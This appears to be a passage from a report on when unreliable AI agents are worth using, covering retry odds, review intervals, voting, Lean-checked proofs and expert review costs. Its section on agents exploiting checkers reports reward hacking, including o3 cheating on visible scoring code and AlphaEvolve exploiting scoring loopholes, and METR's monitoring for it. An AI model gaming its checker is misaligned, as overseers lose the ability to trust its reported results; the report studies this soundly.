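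The test also depends on assumptions that METR's data cannot confirm. Runs of the same task must be independent, and the mix of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length. The result can be read as a change during the work only if a two-hour task is also like the first two hours of a longer one. If longer tasks are harder from the beginning, the test can indicate a rising hazard even when the agent does not become more likely to fail as it works. Zhao suggests checking this by giving agents the same task at several lengths, with repeated runs of each.

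For now, a firm has no good reason to relax its checks just because an agent has worked well for hours, though it also has no solid evidence that agents generally get worse over time.

### When another try helps

METR's repeated runs are more useful for deciding whether to retry a task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded half the time on average. It solved about a third of the tasks in every run, failed another third in every run, and had mixed results on the rest.

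Suppose GPT-5 has a 50% chance on each of the mixed tasks and someone can recognize a correct result. A second try raises the share of solved tasks from 50% to 58%, and five tries raise it to 66%. More tries can't raise it above 67%. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance on every task, five tries would solve 97% of them.

After GPT-5 fails a task once, the task is twice as likely to be one it never solves as one it sometimes solves. A second try therefore succeeds only 17% of the time. If that also fails, a third try succeeds 10% of the time, and a fourth, after three failures, 6%. After one or two failures, it is probably better to change something, such as the instructions or the model, or to give the task to a person.

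GPT-5's pattern is fairly typical. Zhao reports Nguyen and Fithian's finding that repeated runs of a METR task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. But a handful of failed runs doesn't show that a model can never solve a task. With a 10% chance of success on each run, it would fail six times in a row about half the time. An organization with a cheap checker and a large budget might therefore solve some of the tasks that failed on every run after many more tries.

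### How often to check

When an agent's work is checked during the task rather than only at the end, a failure loses only the work done since the last check. We can use the constant-hazard model to calculate a good interval between checks.

Suppose a person reviews the agent's work after every t hours' worth, measured in human working time. Each review costs c, and the agent costs a for each hour's worth of work. If the reviewer finds a mistake, the agent goes back to the last approved state and tries that stretch again. With a hazard of h, a stretch succeeds with probability e^(−ht), so it takes e^(ht) tries on average. Each try costs c + at. The average cost of an hour's worth of approved work is therefore

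(c + at) × e^(ht) / t.

Short intervals mean paying for many reviews, while long ones mean throwing away a lot of work after a mistake. To find the minimum, take the logarithm of the cost and set its derivative to zero. This gives h + a/(c + at) − 1/t = 0, which simplifies to ht(c + at) = c. The solution is

t = (−ch + √(c²h² + 4ach)) / (2ah).

Costs here are measured in hours of a skilled person's pay. If an agent has a half-life of 12 hours (h = 0.058), a review takes an hour (c = 1) and the agent costs a tenth as much as a person for the same work (a = 0.1), the best interval between reviews is about 9 hours.

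| Hours of work between checks | Chance that a stretch passes | Cost per approved hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 1.17 |
| 4 | 79% | 0.44 |
| 9 | 59% | 0.36 |
| 12 | 50% | 0.37 |
| 24 | 25% | 0.57 |

At the best interval, the reviewer rejects about four stretches in ten. This is still the cheapest arrangement, because the agent's time costs little compared with the reviewer's. A review after every hour would cost more than having a person do the work. The exact interval matters little, since anything from 6 to 12 hours costs at most about 6% more than the minimum. Cheaper reviews justify more frequent checks, and if each review took six minutes instead of an hour, the best interval would fall to under 4 hours.

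In practice, several of the assumptions fail.

Real work may be much harder than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Naam compares METR's horizons with data that OpenAI and Google released on how their own staff use AI. Agents there succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upward for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Part of the gap with METR's horizons comes from how length is measured, because an expert may finish a METR task up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. Even so, if the hazard is constant, 80% success at 16 minutes means a half-life of only about 50 minutes. If each review takes an hour, the best interval between reviews is about 65 minutes and each approved hour costs 2.5, far more than doing the work by hand. If each review takes six minutes,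 the cost falls to 0.44 and the agent saves money.

Retries are not independent either. The formula assumes that a failed stretch will eventually succeed, but GPT-5 failed every time on a third of the two-hour tasks. An agent would retry such a stretch forever at the firm's expense, so the firm needs a limit on retries and a person who can take over.

The formula also assumes that every review takes the same time and is always correct. Longer stretches of work usually take longer to review. If each hour's worth of work added six minutes of reading, the best interval would shorten from 9 hours to about 7. Reviewers also miss mistakes, and a mistake that passes one check can spoil everything the agent builds on it.

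The most serious assumption is that the agent can always return to the last approved state. Suppose each failed stretch also does 10 units of irreversible damage. The best interval then falls to under 6 hours, but the cost per approved hour triples to 1.07. More frequent reviews barely reduce the damage, because each review comes after the mistake. Even with a review every minute, the agent would still fail about 0.058 times and do 0.58 units of damage per hour.

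Checking at fixed intervals is therefore the wrong approach when a few actions carry most of the risk. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two of them changed anything outside its own workspace. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person. A review every 20 actions would have interrupted the agent four times and could still have come too late for both. Requiring approval before those two actions would have interrupted it twice, and a careful reviewer could have stopped the message.

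### Checking every step

Where a program can do the checking, it may be worth checking much more often, even after every step, because small errors compound. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error 37% of the time and 1,000 steps almost never. At 99.9% per step, it completes 100 steps 90% of the time and 1,000 steps 37% of the time.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses this calculation from Sinha and colleagues to explain why horizons have grown so quickly. If each step fails independently with a small probability ε, an agent can complete about 0.69/ε steps half the time, so halving the error rate doubles the achievable length. Improving from 99% to 99.9% per step would raise the score on a single-step test by only 0.9 percentage points, but it increases the achievable length from about 69 steps to 693.

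The calculation assumes that one mistake does not affect the next. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave language models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, yet the models' accuracy fell as it went on. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of each model's earlier turns to contain more or fewer mistakes. The more mistakes the record contained, the more the model made next. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned at length before answering largely avoided it.

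This is another reason to correct mistakes early, at least with models that do not reason before they answer. A correction saves the work that depends on the mistake and also removes a bad example from the agent's record. Restarting from a clean record may work better than telling the agent it was wrong, because the agent no longer sees the mistake.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports that the hazard grows with each step and that agents can collapse within sixteen steps when they direct their own work. But its projected success rate falls slowly, from 42% at 8 steps to 24% at 100. Even a constant hazard that gave 42% at 8 steps would bring success close to zero by 100, so the paper's evidence for a growing hazard is hard to interpret.

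In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) used step-by-step checking on a very long task, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. A player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, and their system made all of them correctly.

The system chose each move using fresh calls to a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini. Each call received the rules, a strategy for choosing the next move, and the current position, but not the history of earlier moves, so seeing past mistakes could not make new ones more likely. The system discarded answers that were unusually long or in the wrong format, since these are often signs of faulty reasoning. It repeated the request for each move until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

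This rule works so well because each increase in the required lead sharply reduces errors. Suppose each vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes agree, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^m), where m is the required lead. If p is 99.8%, a single vote per move would produce around 2,000 errors over the whole puzzle. A lead of two votes would reduce that to about four errors, but the chance of a perfect solution would still be only about 1.5%. With a lead of three votes, that chance would be over 99%.

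This reliability takes surprisingly few calls. With p at 99.8%, a lead of three takes only slightly more than three votes per move on average, or about 3.2 million calls in total. Each additional vote in the required lead makes an error about 500 times less likely, so a puzzle with twice as many moves would need hardly any more votes per move. The number of calls needed rises quickly when single votes are less accurate. If p were 60%, even a lead of 30 votes would take roughly 150 calls per move and still produce about five errors over the puzzle.

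Few real tasks suit voting as well as this puzzle does. Every move is the same kind of small problem with one right answer, the researchers supplied the strategy, and a computer can compare two answers exactly. An agent designing software has to decide what the steps are, and two good answers to the same step may look different. Voting also fails when a model makes the same mistake each time, as most models did with the three Zhangs in Claw-Eval. If most votes are wrong, requiring a larger lead only makes the wrong answer more likely to win. The experiment shows that a weak model can follow a narrow procedure extremely reliably, but not that it could have worked out the procedure itself.

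### Stronger models on longer tasks

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) measured how agents' success changes with task length on more ordinary work. It tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. The shortest tasks take a person up to 5 minutes and the longest at least 2 hours. Each model tried every task three times with each of two software set-ups. None of the models is among the strongest available today.

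With the simpler set-up, the average success rate fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 52% on the longest. The decline depended heavily on the type of work. With partial credit for finished subtasks, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight actions from an agent, so a firm that sets its checking interval by human working time would check such work far too often.

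Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than it would if each step had a constant chance of failing. For one model, Qwen3 30B, they raise the success rate on short tasks to the fourth power, which predicts 33% on tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours. The actual rate was 22%. But the fourth power treats the longer tasks as four times as long as the short ones, and a one-hour task is 12 times as long as a 5-minute one. If length is measured in human time, a constant chance of failing per minute would predict much lower success than the models achieved. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 93% of the shortest tasks and 80% of the longest, whereas a constant chance would predict about 17% on the longest if they were 24 times as long.

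Surprisingly, Khanal and colleagues found that breakdowns, in which an agent stops making coherent progress, occurred mostly in strong models. On the longest tasks, DeepSeek V3 broke down in 19% of runs and MiniMax M2.5 in 13%, while most of the weaker models never did. They suggest that strong models try more ambitious strategies, which sometimes lead to a breakdown, while weak models follow simple routines and fail without one.

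The evidence for this pattern is thin, though it would be an important warning about highly capable but erratic agents if it held. The pattern depends on two of the four strongest models. The other two, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.5 Air, broke down in 4% and 0% of their longest runs. The measure is also doubtful. It covers five tool calls at a time and flags a breakdown when the agent's choice of tools becomes too varied. At the threshold the researchers used, an agent has to use at least four different tools in five calls to be flagged. A capable agent might well do that while searching the web, reading a page, saving a file and running a test, whereas an agent stuck in a loop with one tool would not be flagged. DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 were also among the most successful models on these tasks, so many of the flagged runs may have been fine.

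The study also measured how often runs ended before the agent finished the first subtask. For GLM-4.5 Air, this share rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest, and for DeepSeek V3 it rose from 2% to 11%. Khanal and colleagues take this as a sign that mistakes lead to more mistakes, but the simpler explanation that long tasks are harder from the start fits at least as well. Either way, a check after the first subtask would catch many failures before the agent had spent much time on the task.

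Giving agents a notepad for their own observations did not help. On the longer tasks, six models did worse with it and four did about the same, perhaps because writing and rereading notes used up steps and space.

Khanal and colleagues recommend dividing long tasks into short ones and restarting the agent at each boundary. They estimate that this could raise DeepSeek V3's success on the longest tasks from 80% to its short-task rate of 93%. However, the agent has to succeed at every part. With a 93% chance on each of four parts, it would complete all four only about 75% of the time, which is below the original 80%. The gain comes from checking each part and retrying any that fail. With an accurate check and one independent retry per part, the chance of completing all four rises to 98%.

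## Mathematical proofs: many tries and an exact check

An agent that often fails can still be useful if it can try many times and its results can be checked accurately. Mathematics is unusually well suited to this approach because a computer can check a suitably written proof exactly, and a failed proof harms nobody. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of code, far more than anyone could read, yet other mathematicians confirmed within a day that it was correct.

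### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as input. Its zeros, the inputs at which it equals zero, determine how evenly the prime numbers spread out. The zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on are easy to find. The hypothesis is that all the other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how Alpöge and Claude divided the work. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a related result in an easier area of mathematics. That proof relies on a calculus technique that does not work for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced the technique with a long chain of mathematical transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps near the end.

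Alpöge chose the direction but could hardly have approved Claude's steps one by one. Some steps were outside Alpöge's expertise, and Alpöge warned that a summary of those parts might make no sense. A machine-written draft of the whole argument came to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge released only the code, which a computer could check.

### What Lean checks

The code is in Lean, a language for writing theorems and proofs that a computer can verify. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small piece of software called the kernel does this checking. Authors can build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

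Lean keeps the statement of a theorem separate from its proof. Lean's kernel can verify that the proof establishes the statement in the file, but only a person can decide whether that statement matches what the author meant.

The Lean and Mathlib communities published the certification on November 21 in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It uses four criteria from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean.

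The first is that the statement is correct. Mathlib already had a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Under this definition, every s at which the zeta function is zero has real part 1/2, unless s is 1 or has the form −2(n + 1), where n is a natural number. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so −2(n + 1) correctly gives −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must return something for every input, so the definition excludes 1.

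The second criterion is that the code compiles, meaning Lean processes all 175,187 files without an error. Dozens of people ran this test and obtained the same exported proof.

Next, the code has to prove the right statement. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement and found an exact match. Without this comparison, a file could contain a valid proof of a statement that only looks like the Riemann hypothesis.

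The last criterion is that the proof is valid. Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people wrote in different programming languages. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

Most of this checking was quick, although Hindustan Times had suggested that the review could take weeks. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker took about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads and another just over 3 minutes on 64. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden extra assumption. Older versions of two checkers could not process the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it, but a newer version of one of them accepted it the same evening.

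Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the main checks separately and found no errors. On November 25, a group at Anthropic working with Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, over 200 times shorter than the original. Six checkers accepted this version too, in a five-hour run.

Mathematicians know that the proof is correct, but they are still working out how it works and why the theorem is true. Rubinstein is writing a guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. The guide's second draft is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove.

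### What people still have to check

A small mistake in a statement can change a theorem completely. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for any natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. It looks right, and Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so the statement is false because a, b and c can all be 0.

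That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can find a valid proof of a false statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous, because an agent may prove the easier theorem and the kernel will correctly accept the proof. Only someone who reads the statement closely will notice the mistake.

Readers also need to check which theorem the code covers. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, around 45% of them with some Lean code. Of 290 theorems that came with code, about 38 (roughly one in eight) had code that did not state the paper's main result. One paper sets out to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not said that the code covered the main results.

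Human work depends on the length of the statement and its definitions, and hardly at all on the length of the proof. The Riemann hypothesis needed little of this work because Mathlib already had the definitions. Stating the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, in Lean takes more than 10,000 lines of new code. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. The Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who had carefully checked the most complicated of these definitions. According to the post, the best evidence that the statement is right is that the proof works.

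### Why nobody has to watch the search

An agent looking for a proof can fail many times with almost no harm, and its tries take little effort to review. In the worked example of agents A and B, reviewing each failed try was a real burden, and the try could also have done harm before the review. If an agent has a 1% chance of finding a proof on each independent try, 299 tries give it a 95% chance of finding at least one. A mathematician can delete the failed tries, so a failure rate that a firm would never accept in work with its customers is acceptable here.

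One example is Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting the known proof in Lean. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that agents wrote 13 million lines in 11 days, with only occasional high-level guidance from people. They proved about 30,300 theorems and used 29,500 of them. Several earlier attempts had failed, but they supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding boilerplate.

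People used to be much more involved. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years, according to Hales. In September 2025, when the company Math Inc. used AI to formalize a theorem about prime numbers, people still had to step in whenever the system got stuck. Such help is meant to make the search more productive, and it can save a great deal of computing time. A person who approves a customer service agent's refunds, by contrast, is there to prevent harm.

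The search is harmless only if the agent cannot affect anything else. A Lean file is a program, and in theory an AI-generated one could delete files on the computer that runs it. The Xena post describes guarding against this by putting Anthropic's Fermat proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment, before trying to compile it. The final checks of the Riemann hypothesis proof used an exported copy that contained no code to run.

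### Keeping the best of many programs

Lean accepts or rejects a proof, but for many problems a computer can measure how good an answer is. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues introduced in 2025, works on such problems. A person supplies a starting program and a scoring function. Language models then propose changes to the program, and AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new version. It stores promising versions and gives some of them to the language models to change further. This cycle can repeat thousands of times.

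AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or grids of numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Programs can apply such a method repeatedly to large matrices by dividing them into blocks, so using one fewer multiplication each time makes the total for two n × n matrices grow as n^2.792 rather than n^2.807. Anyone can check the method by multiplying out its formulas.

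The researchers also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer for about 75% of them and found a better one for about 20%.

This setting suits a brilliant but erratic agent even better than pass/fail grading does, because AlphaEvolve can build on a near miss instead of counting it as a failure. Its tries are therefore not independent, so the pass@k formula does not describe them. Average proposal quality matters only because bad proposals use up computing time.

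### When the checker makes mistakes

Most work has no checker as exact as Lean. Software tests miss bugs, and only an expert can judge many research papers. Suppose that each try succeeds with probability p, and that the checker accepts every right result but also accepts a wrong one with probability f. A try then produces an accepted right result with probability p and an accepted wrong one with probability (1 − p)f. The share of accepted results that are right is

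p / (p + (1 − p)f).

The number of tries does not appear in this formula. More tries raise the chance that the checker will accept something, but they do not make an accepted result more trustworthy.

| Chance that a try succeeds (p) | f = 10% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |

An agent depends more on its checker when the problem is harder, because fewer of its results are right. A checker that wrongly accepts 1% of bad results works well for an agent that succeeds half the time, but it is of little use for one that succeeds once in a thousand tries. If an agent succeeds on 1% of its tries, the checker can accept only about one in 10,000 wrong results for 99% of accepted results to be right.

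A second check can help a great deal. With p and f both at 1%, the checker accepts about one try in 50, and half of those are wrong. If a person reviews only the accepted results and misses 5% of the wrong ones, the share that is right rises from 50% to 95%. For every 100 tries, the person reads about two results and never sees the 98 or so failures that the checker rejects. This assumes that the person and the checker make unrelated mistakes; the gain is smaller if both miss the same flaws.

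The formula also assumes that p is the same for every task. When it varies, extra tries can make the results worse. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, p is 50% for half of them and zero for the rest, and f is 1%. The agent retries each task until the checker accepts a result or the tries run out.

| Maximum tries per task | Right results accepted | Wrong results accepted | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
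| 1 | 25 | 0.8 | 97% |
| 5 | 48 | 2.9 | 94% |
| 100 | 49.5 | 32 | 61% |

The first few retries are worthwhile, but going from 5 to 100 tries adds only one or two right results and about 29 wrong ones, because nearly all the extra tries go to tasks the agent cannot do. Limiting retries saves money, as it did for long tasks, and also reduces the share of accepted results that are wrong.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan made the general argument in *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024) and tested it on two sets of short programming problems. One was the set of 164 problems that Chen and colleagues had used to test Codex. Models wrote programs, the standard tests served as the checker, and a much larger set of tests showed which accepted programs were wrong.

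Programs that passed the tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models, so a weak enough model could not match a single try by a strong enough one, however many times it retried. When the researchers also penalized accepting a wrong program, the best number of tries was often below ten. Wrong programs that passed the tests also tended to follow coding conventions less well.

These experiments used models from 2024 and simple problems that current models almost always solve. A stronger model raises p, which makes a given checker more trustworthy. Better tests lower f, so the limit found in these experiments can also change. But people mostly use large numbers of tries on problems where p is still low, and the argument applies just as much to those problems.

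Later work on larger software tasks found the same weakness in tests. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) estimated that incomplete tests had raised the reported success rates on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real bugs, by about 6 percentage points. METR found that agents perform substantially worse when graders assess their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. Part of that drop comes from qualities that tests do not try to measure, such as readability.

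### When agents exploit the checker

An agent that searches for anything the checker will accept may find a flaw in the checker, and it can then produce wrong results that pass every time. Treating f as a fixed number, as we have so far, leaves this case out because it assumes that wrong results pass by chance. A longer search makes finding a flaw more likely. An agent that searches less hard may find fewer flaws, but it may also miss good results.

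Even Lean has had this problem. The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one repeatedly halves it when it is even and triples it and adds 1 when it is odd. *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes an apparent disproof that Ramana Kumar posted in July 2026 after working with AI. Lean had accepted a proof that some number never reaches 1, although the proof did not name one.

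Kumar then looked into objections and found that the same approach could make Lean accept any false statement. The proof had relied on a bug in the kernel. Lean's developers fixed the bug about an hour after receiving a report of it, and released the fix the same day.

The release notes from Lean (2026) show why a second checker is not always enough. A separate checker called nanoda did not have this bug, but it had recently had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. If two checkers each accept one in 1,000 wrong proofs and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only one in a million, but this estimate does not hold for a proof designed to get past both or for an agent that keeps trying until a wrong proof is accepted.

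By September, Lean's developers had used AI to look for further weaknesses and, according to later release notes (Lean, 2026), had fixed three more problems that could have let false proofs through. The Riemann hypothesis proof came after these fixes and passed several independently written checkers, including ones with a formal guarantee, so the Collatz bug is not a good reason to doubt it. The bug is, however, a reason to use more than one checker for any surprising result that an AI system finds.

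Ordinary scoring programs are much easier to exploit. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner (2025) ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and found that it sometimes got high scores by exploiting loopholes in the scoring without solving the problem, so they had to design the scoring carefully to prevent this.

When METR looked for cheating by OpenAI's model o3 in 2025, it found that the model cheated in about 30% of runs on one set of research tasks but in fewer than 1% of runs on a broader set. METR suggested that one reason for the gap was that the agent could see the whole scoring program in the first set. The model is now old, so its rates are weak evidence about current agents, but the comparison suggests that hiding the scoring program from an agent can reduce cheating.

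After about 1,000 runs of a new model, METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag possible cheating. Several people then review the flagged runs and correct the automatic scores where necessary. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, although the runs could in theory finish in about a day.

These reviewers examine the agent's steps as well as its score. A proof in Lean doesn't need this review, because its validity doesn't depend on how the agent found it. With a weaker checker, the steps are evidence about whether a success is real. A person can still wait until after the run to examine them, if the agent works in isolation and can do no harm in the meantime.

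## Freelance and research work: results that only an expert can judge

A computer can check a Lean proof within minutes, but no program can reliably judge whether a floor plan suits a client or a paper deserves publication. An expert has to review each result, and the expert's time can cost far more than running the agent. Whether an erratic agent is worth using then depends on how long each review takes and how often the expert misjudges the result.

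### Real projects, human judges

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 projects, most of them past work bought from freelancers. The projects include animations, architectural drawings, web games and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agent gets the client's brief and input files and must deliver the finished work.

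Three people compare each result with the freelancer's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. They don't use a checklist, because the researchers found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%.

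Many of the failures in 2025 were obvious. About 18% of results had corrupted files, and 36% were incomplete; one video, for example, lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. But 46% were of poor quality, which can take training to recognize. As agents stop making the obvious mistakes, the remaining ones will probably take longer to find.

The judges took 11.4 minutes per result on average. A real client would often need longer, because they would have no finished professional version to compare it with. The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they can recognize good work, because two judges who each accepted 2.5% of the results at random would agree about 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as agents' work becomes more complex.

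A client who gives a project to Fable 5.2 can therefore expect acceptable work about two times in five, but can't know in advance which projects will succeed. The client has to check every file against the brief, and then accept the work, ask for another try or hire a freelancer. The benchmark leaves out projects that require discussion with the client, so it doesn't show how often feedback would fix a failed result.

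### Try, review, redo

A simple formula shows when this is worth the trouble. Suppose a professional can do a job in h hours, or can let an agent try it and spend r hours reviewing the result. The agent succeeds with probability w. If it fails, the professional does the job by hand. The expected human time is

r + (1 − w)h.

For a 10-hour job, a success rate of 41% and a one-hour review, the formula gives 1 + 0.59 × 10 = 6.9 hours, a saving of about three hours. If the review took 4.1 hours, the saving would disappear. The agent saves time only if the review takes a smaller share of the job's time than the agent's success rate (r < wh).

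By the same rule, another try after a failure is worth reviewing only if its chance of success is higher than r/h, which is 10% here. If every try had an independent 41% chance, the professional could keep retrying and would review for 1/0.41, or 2.4 hours, on average. But failures tend to repeat. On METR's two-hour tasks, GPT-5's chance of success fell from 50% to 17% after one failure. A 17% chance would still justify a second one-hour review of a 10-hour job, but not a two-hour review.

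*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applied this calculation to 220 real professional tasks, such as preparing spreadsheets, slides and reports. OpenAI built the benchmark with experts from 44 occupations, who had 14 years of experience on average. An expert took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's result, or 27% as long. By the rule above, a model had to succeed on more than about 27% of tasks to save any time.

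The table shows how fast an expert would work with each model, relative to working alone. A number below 1 means the model slows the expert down.

| Model | Success rate | One try, then redo by hand | Retry until it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-5 produced a result about 90 times as fast as an expert, but review and rework took away almost all of that advantage. The last column also assumes that a model is as likely to succeed after a failure as before it. Patwardhan and colleagues consider this too harsh on the models, since an expert would improve the instructions after each failure. The assumption could equally be too generous, if the model keeps failing for the same reason.

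The standard for success matters even more. Here a result counted as a success only if an expert preferred it to another professional's work. Other experts who re-examined GPT-5's losing results rated only about 29% of them bad or catastrophic, and most of the rest acceptable but weaker than the human version. If a client accepted anything usable, they would reject at most about 18% of all GPT-5's results, and an expert would work roughly 2.2 times as fast with the model as without it.

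These models are now old. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete its own researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If reviewing an agent's work takes 27% of the time a person would need to do the task, as in GDPval, the agents would have slowed researchers down on both kinds of task in March. By October they would have saved 19% of the time on the shorter tasks and 8% on the longer ones.

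Success rates varied widely between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. At a review cost of 27%, the coding tasks would still not be worth delegating. The review may also take longer than it first appears. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that need substantial correction.

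People don't have to wait for a finished result, so they can save time that the formula leaves out. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants worked alongside an AI model to make a training script run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot compares two models, so it doesn't show how much time either saves over working alone. Participants could also measure their progress by timing the script, while a designer or lawyer can't measure their work this way.

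### Failures that the reviewer misses

So far the reviewer has been perfect. Suppose instead that the reviewer misses a share m of the failures, and that each missed failure eventually costs the equivalent of d hours of work. The expected cost becomes

r + (1 − w)[(1 − m)h + md].

The next table uses the same 10-hour job and 41% success rate, with invented figures for how much a longer review helps.

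| Review | Failures missed | Cost if d = 10 | Cost if d = 50 | Cost if d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 30% | 6.4 | 13.5 | 22.3 |
| 1 hour | 10% | 6.9 | 9.3 | 12.2 |
| 2 hours | 5% | 7.9 | 9.1 | 10.6 |

A quick look is best when a missed failure wastes no more time than redoing the job would take. If each missed failure wastes 50 hours, a quick look is worse than not using the agent at all, and even careful reviews save less than an hour. If it wastes 100 hours, the professional should do the job by hand, at least if people rarely make such mistakes themselves.

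Patwardhan and colleagues did not count the harm from catastrophic mistakes in their estimates. The experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing results catastrophic, meaning that using them could have caused serious harm, for example through a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. These made up about 2% of all its results. With one try per task, GPT-5 saves experts about 73 hours over 100 tasks, so one missed catastrophe whose harm outweighed that saving would cancel it.

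Experts can miss a lot when they judge results. In GDPval, two experts who compared the same results agreed only 71% of the time. If every comparison had one right answer and the experts erred independently, each would be wrong about one time in six. Some of their disagreement is surely about taste, though, and a layout the client dislikes does much less harm than a wrong diagnosis.

### Research that depends on a rare success

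A freelance client needs a particular job done, whereas a researcher can often fail at most things as long as something eventually works. In the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Two of the most active contributors said that most of their time went into ideas that did not work, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive*.

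Agents that fail in most runs sometimes produce an excellent result. *ResearchGym* (2026) tests whether agents can improve on the methods that researchers had to beat in published papers. An agent based on GPT-5 did so in only one of 15 runs, but in that run it also outperformed the human comparison. Averaging the 15 runs would hide this result and make the agent look almost useless.

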